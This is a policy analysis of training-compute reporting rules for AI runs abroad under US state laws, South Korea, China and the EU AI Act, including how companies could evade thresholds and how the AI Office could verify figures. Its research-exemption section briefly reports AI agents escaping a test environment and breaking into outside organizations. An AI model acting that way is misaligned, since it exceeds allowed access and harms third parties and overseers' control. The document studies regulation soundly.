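| | US laboratory in Abu Dhabi | Chinese laboratory in Thailand | Emirati laboratory at home | US company's Malaysian subsidiary |
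|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 US proposal (never in force) | Yes | No | No | Only if the parent itself conducts the run |
| California, SB 53 | Yes | Wording fits, reach doubtful | Wording fits, reach doubtful | Probably, through the Californian parent |
| New York, RAISE (from January 2027) | Yes | No | No | Only if part of the work happens in New York |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Yes, if it meets the other criteria | No | No | No |
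| China, filing rule | No | Yes | No | No |

The American laboratory would have to report under three laws, and also under the EU's rule if it sold in the EU. The Emirati laboratory has no clear duty under any of them. If it were a government institute, New York's law would probably not cover it even if it had customers in New York, because the law's definition of a "person" includes only nongovernmental organizations.

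The Chinese laboratory's reporting duties depend almost entirely on where it offers the chatbot. If it opened the service to users in New York and Seoul, it could come under two more laws, even if the training stayed the same. None of the duties in its column depends on the training being in Thailand. California's law is the only enacted one that might cover the Malaysian run as described, and whether it does depends on the parent's role. A company could avoid that question by keeping its Californian staff off the project.

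### How runs escape each trigger

A reporting duty tied to nationality follows the developer to any host country, and the home state can enforce it at the developer's headquarters. But companies can change nationality fairly easily, particularly if the test is where they are incorporated, as it was in the 2024 proposal. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance all have top holding companies registered in the Cayman Islands, so an incorporation test would treat all three as Caymanian. A headquarters test avoids that result, but headquarters can move too. Manus, an AI agent company founded in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Manus was known for agents built on other companies' models rather than for training its own, but a company that trains models could move too.

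Joint ventures are harder for a nationality rule to handle. If an American and an Emirati company form a jointly owned company in Abu Dhabi to train a model, that company is not "organized under the laws of the United States", so the 2024 proposal would not have covered it. California's wording has a different gap because it covers a person only if that person "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to exceed the threshold. If one company trains a model with 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP and an unrelated partner continues the training with another 6.2 × 10^25, the result is a frontier model, but on a literal reading neither company is a frontier developer. A court might reject that reading. New York has largely closed this gap by defining a "person" to include joint ventures and any "group of persons acting in concert".

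If reporting duties depended on the place of training, local officials could check the reports of every developer training in a local data center, including companies whose home governments require nothing. But developers choose where to train, so they could avoid the rule by moving. Singapore's halt on new data centers sent builders to Johor, and a developer that rents its chips can move much faster than a company that has to build.

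A developer can avoid a simple territorial rule without relocating, by splitting a run between countries. If it does half of the 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in Malaysia and half in Thailand, and each country counts only the operations on its own soil, neither total reaches the 10^26 threshold. New York's phrase "in whole or in part" solves this on paper, because doing any part of the work in the state can bring the whole model under the rule. But if Malaysia used the same wording, it would still have to find out how much compute was used in Thailand, and would again rely on the developer's word for that half.

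A rule based on the place of sale is much harder to avoid for a developer that wants customers there, but it misses models the developer only uses internally. If the report is due only at release, it also comes after the training run has ended, when the cloud company in country B may have already deleted its logs or given the chips to another customer.

A rule based on the ultimate parent would cover the Malaysian subsidiary, because the parent would have to report every large run in its group, wherever the subsidiary was registered. The parent can usually order the subsidiary to hand over the logs. US export law already takes into account where a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters, and tax authorities already collect reports on whole corporate groups from the parent. None of the enacted laws in the table requires the parent to report a subsidiary's training.

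Deciding who controls whom is difficult. California and New York define affiliates by control, and in a joint venture owned half and half, both owners could deny having control. Influence can also come through financing rather than shares, as with Alibaba's reported financing of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company. One fix would be to make every owner above a set share responsible for the report unless another owner has already filed it. This could produce some duplicate reports, but those are a much smaller problem for a verifier than missing ones.

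Combining the parent and sale triggers would cover most runs, and the parent's duty to report could apply before training starts. The Emirati laboratory would still fall outside both triggers unless the UAE adopted its own rule. Other governments have little basis for demanding a report from it, except perhaps the United States if the chips are American.

### Objections from host states and companies

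Host states may object to foreign reporting rules even when no foreign official visits, as Tan expected them to object to American rules. A report's contents can strengthen the objection. The 2023 executive order, for example, required companies to report the location and total computing power of large clusters. If every home state demanded this from its companies abroad, the United States and China could each build a partial inventory of Malaysia's data centers, while Malaysia, without a rule of its own, might know less than either. This is a good reason for Malaysia to receive the same reports, but a weaker reason to oppose the home state's rule, since a company reporting on its own training from its own headquarters intrudes on the host far less than an inspection would.

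Companies object more to duplicate reports. In August 2025 OpenAI asked California's governor to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. The overlap has grown since then. A developer must report a serious safety incident to California within 15 days of discovering it, but New York allows only 72 hours. According to Hashim and colleagues, none of the three proposals in Congress would override stronger state laws, so a federal law might add another set of reports to the existing ones.

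The paperwork does not look very heavy. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that its 2024 proposal would take newly reporting companies a combined 5,000 hours a year. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one person's time. Even ten such regimes would occupy fewer than two full-time employees at each company. With only five companies, the hours for each would triple, but the labor would still cost little compared with the training.

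Confidentiality is a better objection. The bureau called the information "extremely sensitive", and it could leak from each additional government that receives it. A single report that several governments accepted would reduce both problems. New York's law is a small step in that direction because it lets state regulators accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal rule on incident reporting. The provision covers only federal rules, so a report filed with South Korea or the EU would not count.

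## Which foreign training runs the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act regulates access to the EU market, so it covers a training run anywhere in the world if the developer goes on to offer the model in the EU. Coverage therefore depends heavily on what the developer plans to do with the model and when the developer decides.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a simplification law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the new text, shows no changes to the provisions on foreign providers, market placement and research. The best guide to Articles 51 to 54 is still the European Commission's guidelines of 18 July 2025, which quote the Act's original wording. Mayer Brown (2026) dates guidelines on the same subject to 18 July 2026, probably by mistake.

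### From sale to notification

Under Article 2, the Act applies to providers that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market, wherever the providers are based. Article 3 defines a provider as whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, so a company that pays someone else to train its model is still the provider. Placing a model on the market means supplying it there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. The European Commission's examples of this include offering the model through a website chatbot, a phone app, a downloadable file or an API (a connection through which customers' software sends requests to the model).

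The model also has to be general-purpose. Under the Commission's rule of thumb, a model qualifies if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. A weather model trained with 10^24 FLOP doesn't qualify, because it can do only a narrow set of tasks.

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Such a model is classified as having systemic risk, and its provider must evaluate it, mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The provider can contest the classification, but it has to prove its case, and its duties continue while the European Commission decides. The provider can't use safeguards as an argument, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risk they are meant to control.

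Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. The notice should give the compute estimate to two significant figures and describe how the provider reached it. Providers may choose their own estimation method. A provider that uses the hardware formula would have to mention chips and training days, but one that multiplies parameters by tokens could probably file a complete notice without mentioning chips.

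Article 54 requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint an authorized representative in the EU before placing the model on the market. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up the model's technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and answers requests from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The documentation covers training compute, training time and energy use, so the representative will have the developer's compute figure on file, but it could be a law firm that has never seen a scheduler log.

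### What counts toward the total

As a general rule, the European Commission says providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes compute for pre-training (the main run, which builds general abilities from a large dataset) and fine-tuning. If a provider merges several models or starts from an existing model's weights, the compute used to train those earlier models counts too.

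The Commission considers a model's life cycle to begin at the start of the large pre-training run, after any smaller experimental runs. All the provider's later work on the model, before or after release, counts as part of the same model. A developer that used 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training in Malaysia and then 4 × 10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning in Thailand would have one model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold. Splitting a run between countries therefore doesn't keep a model below the threshold, as it would under a simple territorial rule.

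Some of the exclusions are more useful to a developer that wants to stay under the threshold. The total leaves out compute used to train auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning, and compute used to train the larger parent model in distillation. The developer in the running example could keep its 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP model in-house and sell Europeans only a distilled version made with 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Compute used to generate private training data with the larger model counts toward the total, but compute used to train that model does not, so the distilled version could stay below 10^25 FLOP.

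The Commission might argue that the small model is a later stage of the big one, since it treats a provider's later work on a model as part of the same life cycle and mentions distillation in that discussion, but the guidelines don't settle this. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities are equivalent, though it would first have to become aware of the model.

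The 30% error margin matters most near the threshold. A developer can estimate 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith and file nothing, even though the true figure is 1.04 × 10^25.

### When someone else modifies the model

The European Commission treats a company that modifies another company's model as the provider of the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If the original has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version does too, and the modifier has to send its own notice.

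For the model in the running example, a third of the original training compute is about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, or 30 days on the same 20,000 chips. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is instead a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The same cluster would pass that in five days, and the 2,304 Blackwell chips that INF Tech rents in Jakarta would pass it in about 17 days. If a developer keeps its compute secret, its customers may therefore have to register as providers after much less training.

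The EU rule covers a case that California's law misses, in which two unrelated companies train the same model one after the other. If each uses 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the second adds as much compute as the first used, so it is clearly a provider.

The Commission's criterion for modified models leaves a smaller gap just below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2.5 × 10^24, the total is 1.15 × 10^25, but neither company has to notify the Commission under this criterion. The first stayed below the threshold, and the second added only 28% of the original compute. The criterion is indicative, and the Commission has said it may change its approach as modifications get bigger.

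### The running example

The developer in country A has to notify, because it sells the model in the EU under its own name. The cloud company from country C and the data center operator in country B do not have to.

The duty to notify the European Commission arises before much of the training has happened. The Commission wants developers to estimate their total training compute before the large pre-training run begins, since they have to book the chips in advance. A developer that has reserved 20,000 H100s for 90 days already knows it will use about 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Even if it makes the calculation just before the run starts, its two weeks to notify expire on day 14, and the run passes the 10^25 FLOP threshold on day 15. If the developer planned a short run and then extended it, the two weeks would start when it realized that the longer run would exceed the threshold.

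An early notice, like the advance reports in the American proposal of 2024, lets a verifier ask for logs in time. The developer may not appoint an EU representative until much later, because Article 54 requires one only before the developer places the model on the EU market. During the 90 days of training, the AI Office may therefore have no contact except the developer in country A.

Early notice is unreliable because it depends on the developer's intentions. The Commission expects it from developers that train a model "with a view to" placing it on the EU market. A developer that hasn't decided whether to launch in Europe can argue that it isn't yet a provider and has nothing to notify. If it decides six months after training ends, the notice may come too late to save any logs. Outsiders will rarely be able to show that it decided earlier.

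### Models the developer never sells in the EU

The Act's rules for general-purpose models don't apply if nobody supplies the model in the EU, however large the training run was. For example, a Beijing laboratory that trains a model in Thailand and serves only the Chinese public has no obligations to the Commission under these rules.

The Act can also cover a developer whose customer brings the model to Europe. Suppose the developer licenses its model to a software company in Singapore, which builds it into a product and sells the product in France. The European Commission then treats the model as being on the EU market, and the developer is its provider unless it has clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use in the EU. *Are you a GPAI model provider*, a guide by the law firm Weil, advises American developers that want to stay outside the Act to write this exclusion into their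 contracts.

The exclusion makes the Singapore company the provider of the model. It may then have to report the compute of a training run it had no part in, using whatever the developer chooses to tell it. This is bad for a verifier because the legal duty now lies with a company that has none of the records.

### Models used only inside the company

According to Weil, the Act generally doesn't cover models a company uses only internally, but the exceptions are broad. The European Commission considers a model to be on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties, or that affect the rights of people in the Union. A foreign company that never released its model but used it to screen job applicants in Spain would probably be covered.

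The harder case is a developer that uses an unreleased model to write code and run experiments for its next product. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns that companies can't assume in-house models fall outside the Act, and points to the companies' own statements about how much their research relies on AI. If an internal model does much of the work on a product sold in Europe, it is arguably essential to that product. The company could reply that its engineers would have built the same product without the model, only more slowly.

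The Act can also cover a system because of where its users are. It applies when a provider puts an AI system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a legal memorandum from the safety organization Apollo Research, argues that internal use brings a system under the Act unless the company developed and deployed it solely for scientific research. On that reading, the Act could cover a developer whose staff in Paris used the model every day, but one whose staff all worked in San Francisco would be covered only if another provision applied. However, recital 97 in the Act's preamble leaves out models used for purely internal processes, and Pistillo accepts that the question is still open.

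The delay alone can be long. Pistillo notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it.

### Open weights from a company with no EU presence

Uploading a model to a public repository from which Europeans can download it counts as placing it on the EU market, even if the developer has no office, staff or revenue there. The developer is the provider, rather than the repository that hosts the file.

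The Act exempts providers of open-source models from appointing a representative and keeping the usual technical documentation, unless the model has systemic risk. The developer in the running example would still have to notify the European Commission and appoint a representative even if it made its model open source.

The developer could try to avoid this by forbidding use in the EU in the license. That license would no longer count as free and open-source under the guidelines, but a developer that had stayed off the EU market wouldn't need the open-source exemption. It is unclear from the guidelines whether a license term is a clear and unequivocal exclusion if people in the EU can still download the model.

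*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) raises a similar problem for academics, who may fall under the Act when they publish models with their papers. Few academics train models using close to 10^25 FLOP.

### The dispute over research

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model before anyone places it on the market or puts it into service, but it does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. Article 2(6) exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models in research, development or prototyping before release.

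These provisions became contentious after OpenAI agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That summer, an Anthropic model also gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Scannell thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary on unreleased models, reaches a similar conclusion from the Act's definitions. A provider is someone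 who places a model on the market, and a model still in research doesn't count as a general-purpose model, so it is doubtful whether the duties apply to a model its developer never meant to release.

An unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission won't enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. This position is narrower than some coverage suggests. Bot Mutiny adds that the OpenAI incident affected customers in the EU and that the Commission compares it to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The Act's exception for real-world testing gives the Commission's view some support, although an accidental break-in doesn't fit easily into the category of testing. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents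 may not be.

Even if the Commission's argument were accepted, it would change little for training compute. A training run normally affects nobody outside the data center, so a developer that trains a research model abroad and keeps it contained would still not have to report anything.

Scannell's reading also has a problem if the exemption covers everything before release. Article 52 requires providers to give notice once they know that a model *will* pass the threshold, and according to the preamble, they can know this before training is complete. If the Act exempted all development before release, this early notice would apply to little besides further training of models already on the market. It makes more sense to read the exemption as leaving the notification duty intact for models that the developer intends to sell in the EU. No court has yet ruled on the point.

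### Copyright and the reach of EU law

The EU's most ambitious claim over training abroad concerns copyright. EU law lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining (automated analysis of large amounts of material) unless the rights holder has opted out, for example with a machine-readable notice on a website. Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including these opt-outs. Under Recital 106, this duty applies to everyone who places such a model on the EU market, wherever the copying took place.

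Copyright is normally territorial, so each country's law applies to copying done there. In *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, a policy brief supported by Meta and Google, Quintais (2025) asks whether a developer can release a model in the EU after training it lawfully in a country with different copyright rules. If the developer in the running example copied its training data in country B, where the law allowed it to ignore opt-outs, it broke no law there, and EU copyright law wouldn't ordinarily apply to the copying.

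Supporters of a broad reading can argue that respecting opt-outs is a condition of selling a model in the EU, wherever it was trained. On a narrow reading, a policy to comply with EU copyright law only has to cover copying which that law governs. The narrow reading fits the principle that recitals help to interpret a law but can't create duties that its articles don't contain. However, developers could then escape the copyright rule by moving their training abroad, which the recital was meant to prevent.

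The compute rule requires much less of developers than the copyright rule. Country B could reasonably complain that the EU was deciding what companies may copy within Country B's borders, but the compute rule lets a developer train there however it likes, as long as it reports the amount of compute it used to the Commission.

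## How the EU AI Office can check a compute figure from abroad

The AI Office can demand a compute figure from any developer that sells its model in the EU, wherever the developer trained it, and the Commission can fine the developer if the figure is false. Checking the figure is much harder, because the AI Act gives the Office powers over the company that provides the model but not over the cloud company, the landlord or the power company, which hold most of the physical evidence.

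### What the developer has to write down

Annex XI of the Act requires a model's technical documentation to cover the computational resources used in training, the training time, "other relevant details related to the training" and the known or estimated energy consumption. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code that most of the largest developers have signed, includes a *Model Documentation Form* for recording this information.

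The developer enters the training compute to at least two significant figures and describes how it measured or estimated the total. It also enters the training time in calendar days and in "hardware days" for each type of chip. One hardware day is one chip running for a day. In the running example, an honest form would list 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, 90 calendar days and 1.8 million H100-days. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, the form would also list about 60,000 megawatt-hours of electricity.

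Hardware days are the most useful of these figures for a verifier because they convert directly into GPU-hours, which appear on the cloud company's bill. But the form accepts a single significant figure, so the developer could round 1.8 million hardware days to 2 million. The Office would know only that the true number was between 1.5 and 2.5 million, or 5.1 to 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilization.

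The form has no field for the data center, the cloud company or the country where training took place. The phrase "other relevant details" in Annex XI is broad enough for the Commission to argue that location belongs in the documentation, but a developer that fills in the form has done what the Code requires. The developer can enter "N/A" for energy if it lacks critical information from its compute provider, as long as it describes the type of information it lacks. It can therefore omit the energy figure if a data center's owner abroad won't share meter readings.

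Developers send the form to the Office only on request. They keep earlier versions until ten years after the model's release, but the Code's transparency chapter doesn't require them to keep the scheduler logs or invoices behind the figures. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommended that developers also keep the specifications and measured utilization of the clusters used in each phase of training.

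The exemption for open-source models without systemic risk can let a developer that understates its compute also avoid the paperwork that might expose the understatement.

### Requests for information

The European Commission publishes the Act's current text online, including the July 2026 amendments. Article 91 covers requests for information, Article 92 covers evaluations, Article 93 covers corrective measures, and Article 101 covers fines.

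Under Article 91, the Commission can request the technical documentation and "any additional information" it needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. It has to state the legal basis and purpose of the request, set a deadline and mention the fines for wrong or misleading answers. The provider's lawyers may reply, but the provider remains responsible for what they write.

This wording is broad enough to cover training logs, checkpoints (saved copies of the model from different stages of training), invoices and the name of the data center. The Office has good reason to ask for the name, because it can't test a compute figure without knowing whose machines produced it. It can give this reason if a developer objects that location has nothing to do with compliance because the Act lets it train anywhere.

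Read literally, however, Article 91 binds only the developer. The Commission sends its request to "the provider", the provider or its representative must answer, and Article 101 allows fines only against providers. So the cloud company from country C and the landlord in country B can ignore a request from the Commission without breaking the Act.

Some cloud companies, including Google and Alibaba, also provide AI models, so the Office can certainly send them requests. But a request has to help the Office assess the recipient's own compliance, so Google could reasonably decline to answer questions about a customer's training run.

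The Office can still get some of the cloud company's records indirectly, by telling the developer to ask for them. If the rental contract entitles the developer to its allocation records, failing to produce them looks like a refusal. If the contract doesn't, and the cloud company declines to share them, the developer has a decent defense, because the Commission can fine it only for acting intentionally or negligently.

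Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary version, in which the EU encourages developers to obtain cloud records as proof of compliance. They prefer this partly because about 75% of data centers are outside Europe, so a legal duty on cloud companies would require extraterritorial enforcement or help from other governments. But a voluntary scheme would mostly reassure the Office about developers that had little to hide.

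### Access to the model and its machines

If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and can request access to the model, including its source code.

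Article 2 of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, in force since August 10, 2026, lists the kinds of access the Commission may request, including source code, model weights and "the infrastructure used for hosting" the model. It does not mention the training cluster or its logs.

In ordinary technical usage, hosting infrastructure means the servers that run a finished model for its users, which may be in a different country from the training cluster. If the developer in the example serves Europeans from a data center in Ireland, the Commission could inspect those servers without learning anything about the 90 days of training in country B.

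The Commission could argue for a broader reading, because the list is open-ended and access may include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". If the developer's engineers can open the training logs, the Commission could claim the same right. But Article 92 authorizes access to the *model*. Training logs record how the model was made but aren't part of it, and an implementing regulation can't expand the law it implements.

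This may not matter for the logs, since the Office can request them as information under Article 91. It matters more for the cluster, where a verifier would want to count chips, match serial numbers and read activity counters. Even on the broad reading, the Office would probably get only a remote login through the developer's account, and its staff would still need country B's permission to enter the building.

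After the 90 days, the cloud company can rent the chips to another customer. The developer can then no longer give the AI Office access to them, however the regulation is interpreted. The regulation doesn't require anyone to preserve the machines or their records.

An evaluation can still establish one input to the compute estimate. An expert can count the model's parameters from the weights and use the code to work out how many are active for each token. The estimate also requires the number of training tokens, which the expert can't determine from the finished model.

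### Measures, interim orders and fines

Article 93 lets the Commission ask the provider to take measures, from improving its documentation to withdrawing the model from the EU market. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk during talks with the Office, the Commission can make them binding. A commitment to have the cloud company preserve records of the next training run would be very useful, but the Commission would have to explain how keeping records reduces a systemic risk.

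The Commission can also act before it opens formal proceedings. Article 5 of the implementing regulation allows interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market. The Commission must have prima facie evidence of an infringement, and the matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

A large mismatch between a reported compute figure and other evidence might meet the first condition. The second is harder to meet because a wrong figure does no damage by itself, so the Commission would probably also need evidence of dangerous capabilities. The regulation doesn't specify the type of interim measure, and the best one for checking compute might be an order for the developer to keep its logs and ask its cloud company to do the same. But that order would have to meet the same urgency test, and it wouldn't bind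 the cloud company.

Article 101 sets a single ceiling on fines of 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It covers breaking the Act's rules, failing to answer information requests or giving misleading answers, refusing a measure, and denying access to the model. Secondary accounts disagree about these fines. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower ceiling, absent from Article 101, of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for developers that ignore information requests or deny access. Those figures match the Act's separate ceiling for misleading national authorities, which may explain the confusion.

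The single ceiling on fines helps a verifier because a developer can't lower the maximum fine it faces by refusing to answer instead of admitting a violation. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, says in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* that refusal is "finable on its own".

For a young company, though, the maximum fine may be small compared with the cost of training. A developer with €500 million in turnover can be fined at most €15 million, while the 43.2 million GPU-hours in the running example would cost about $130 million at $3 each. Losing the European market would usually hurt such a company more than the fine.

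The Commission has five years from the infringement to impose a fine, and each request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. It can also reopen a case that it closed because of incorrect or misleading information. However, the cloud company might delete its scheduler logs within months, long before these time limits expire.

### What the Digital Services Act allows

The Commission has much stronger investigative powers over large online platforms. Under Article 67 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online services, it can question the platform and other businesses that may know about a suspected infringement, including auditors. Article 69 lets officials inspect the premises of any of these businesses, examine records and demand explanations of computer systems. Fines can reach 6% of turnover, and a company that keeps refusing to comply can face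 daily penalties. Article 101 of the AI Act mentions "periodic penalty" payments but sets no rate for them.

If the AI Office had the same powers, the power to question third parties would help it more than the power to inspect. Suppose the cloud company from country C has a subsidiary in Dublin. The Commission could ask the company for its allocation records and, if the company refused, collect a penalty from its assets in the EU. Inspectors could search the Dublin office, but they couldn't enter the data center in country B. The Commission couldn't enforce either power against a cloud company with no business in the EU.

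The Office may also have some powers to inspect AI systems. Christoph describes a proposal in the Digital Omnibus to give the Office exclusive supervision of AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model. EU market surveillance law generally allows on-site inspections of such products. But those powers cover the finished system, so using them to audit a training run would be hard to justify, and they do not apply outside the EU.

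### If the developer reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP

Suppose the developer in the running example trains with 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP but writes 9 × 10^24 on the form. It sends no notification, since the figure on the form is below the threshold, and it keeps the form in its own files. The Office would need some other reason to investigate, such as a model that performs suspiciously well, press reports about a 20,000-chip contract, or a message from an employee through the Office's whistleblower tool.

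The Office's first step would be to request the form and the records behind it. A careful developer would make all its false figures agree with one another:

| | Actual run | Consistent false report | Possible independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-days at 40% utilization | 1.8 million | About 260,000 | Cloud company's bill |
| Days on 20,000 chips | 90 | About 13 | Scheduler records |
| Training tokens, for 500 billion parameters | 20.5 trillion | 3 trillion | Training logs and checkpoints |
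| Electricity at 1.4 kW per chip | About 60,000 MWh | About 8,800 MWh | Site meter |

Erben and colleagues recommend comparing estimates from hardware, model size and energy use, and treating a mismatch of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. That threshold is too loose for this case, because the developer has understated its compute by a factor of seven. A tighter threshold would produce some false alarms, since hardware and parameter estimates can differ by a factor of two even when the developer reports honestly. No threshold would catch the false report above, because its figures match perfectly.

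The Office therefore needs at least one input from another source. The easiest to get is the parameter count, which can be read from the weights. If the model has 500 billion parameters, all active for each token, the developer must claim that it trained on only 3 trillion tokens, or six per parameter. Developers commonly use 20 or more, so this would be a strange choice for an expensive model. The Office could then ask for checkpoints and logs to show where training stopped. Faking a complete and consistent set would take considerable effort.

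The AI Office can also check the figure against the model's test results. Larger training runs tend to produce better models in a fairly predictable way, so an expert can work backward from the results to a rough compute figure. But the developer could credit better data or algorithms for strong results, and a sevenfold gap is probably too small for test results alone to settle the dispute.

The bill would be much stronger evidence. If it shows 20,000 H100s for 90 days, the developer can't explain the gap by low utilization, because the chips would have had to run at under 6% of their peak speed. Large training runs typically achieve 20 to 60%, and even at 20% the total would be 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer would have to say that the model used only about 15% of the chip time and that the rest went to failed experiments, other models or serving users. This could be true for some developers,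 so the Office would need the allocation records to see which jobs ran on the chips.

If country B's law forbids handing over those records, the Office still has whatever the developer keeps at its headquarters in country A, which should include the contract, the invoices and perhaps the training logs. It also has the weights and its own tests. But it might never establish whether the developer used the chips for this model, and the Commission can't fine the developer for a false figure without proving it false.

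The Commission could more easily prove that the developer failed to answer, and the maximum fine is the same. The developer would reply that it had no lawful way to comply. The Commission might answer that the developer chose the host country and should have arranged for copies elsewhere before training began. That answer seems fair for a company that knew it would sell in Europe, but the Act doesn't expressly require such copies and no court has ruled on the question.

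If the Commission's aim is to make the model safer, it may not need to resolve the dispute. It could designate the model as having systemic risk because of its capabilities, and the developer would then have the same safety duties as if it had reported the true figure. The Office still wouldn't know how much compute the developer had used.

### Use of the powers since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. According to the European Commission's FAQ *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and use formal powers when those aren't enough. Informal talks can be slow, however. The Next Web reports that the EU spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed in June, when the Commission could not yet compel access.

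The Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission had asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluators and how they monitor the use of their models. The Commission also questioned more than 30 companies about copyright.

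Euractiv adds that if a company doesn't answer a request, the Commission can send a second one, after which the company risks a fine. Article 101 doesn't require the second request. Sending one may be good administrative practice, but in a compute dispute it would give the developer or its cloud company more time, and records could disappear in the meantime.

After their agents' break-ins in the summer, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for more information about the breaches and whether they had affected organizations in the EU. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the Office judged these insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarized in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the replies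 in early December and that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. Lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers the incidents, because of its research exemption.

None of the publicly reported requests concerns training compute. The closest is a question about how developers protect the physical infrastructure for their models. The answers might reveal where some of the machines are, but Virkkunen said the question was meant to help prevent people or AI from stealing a model. The full questionnaires aren't public, so they could include routine questions about compute, but nothing public indicates that the Office has challenged anyone's compute figure.

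Staffing may limit how often the AI Office checks compute figures. Christoph wrote in May 2026 that the unit overseeing models with systemic risk was small and that the pool of qualified outside evaluators was even smaller. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Since then the Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. The Office can request a form and check its arithmetic quickly, but it needs people who have run large clusters to look for forgeries in months of training logs.

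Most of those people work for AI developers or cloud companies. When the Commission appoints an outside expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with *any* provider over at least the previous 12 months, as well as shared staff or ownership. An engineer who recently left one laboratory might therefore be unsuitable to check another's logs. The Commission can keep a standing list of approved experts, which would let it settle some of these questions before a dispute begins and the cloud company starts deleting records.

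## Laws that keep training records in the host country

If the AI Office asks for a cloud company's allocation records, the developer may reply that sending them would be a crime in the country where they are kept. That reply relies on a blocking statute, which typically punishes anyone who hands records to a foreign court or authority without permission, but allows exceptions through a ministry or a treaty procedure. The foreign order stays valid in the country that issued it, so without an exception the company has to break one country's law to obey the other's.

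Laws in the developer's home country, rather than the host country, are often the obstacle to sharing training records with outside verifiers. Malaysia, for example, appears to have no general ban on sending technical records to foreign regulators, while China does. If a Beijing laboratory trains in Malaysia but keeps its only logs at headquarters, it needs the Chinese government's approval to share logs that it could probably have shared from Malaysia.

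### The main blocking laws

| Law | What it covers | What makes disclosure lawful | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, Data Security Law, Article 36 | Any data stored in mainland China | Approval from the Chinese authorities | 5 million yuan (about $700,000), possibly the business license |
| China, Personal Information Protection Law, Article 41 | Personal data stored in mainland China | Approval from the Chinese authorities | 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover |
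| France, Law 68-678 | Economic, commercial, industrial, financial and technical records | A treaty procedure | Six months in prison; €18,000 for a person, €90,000 for a company |
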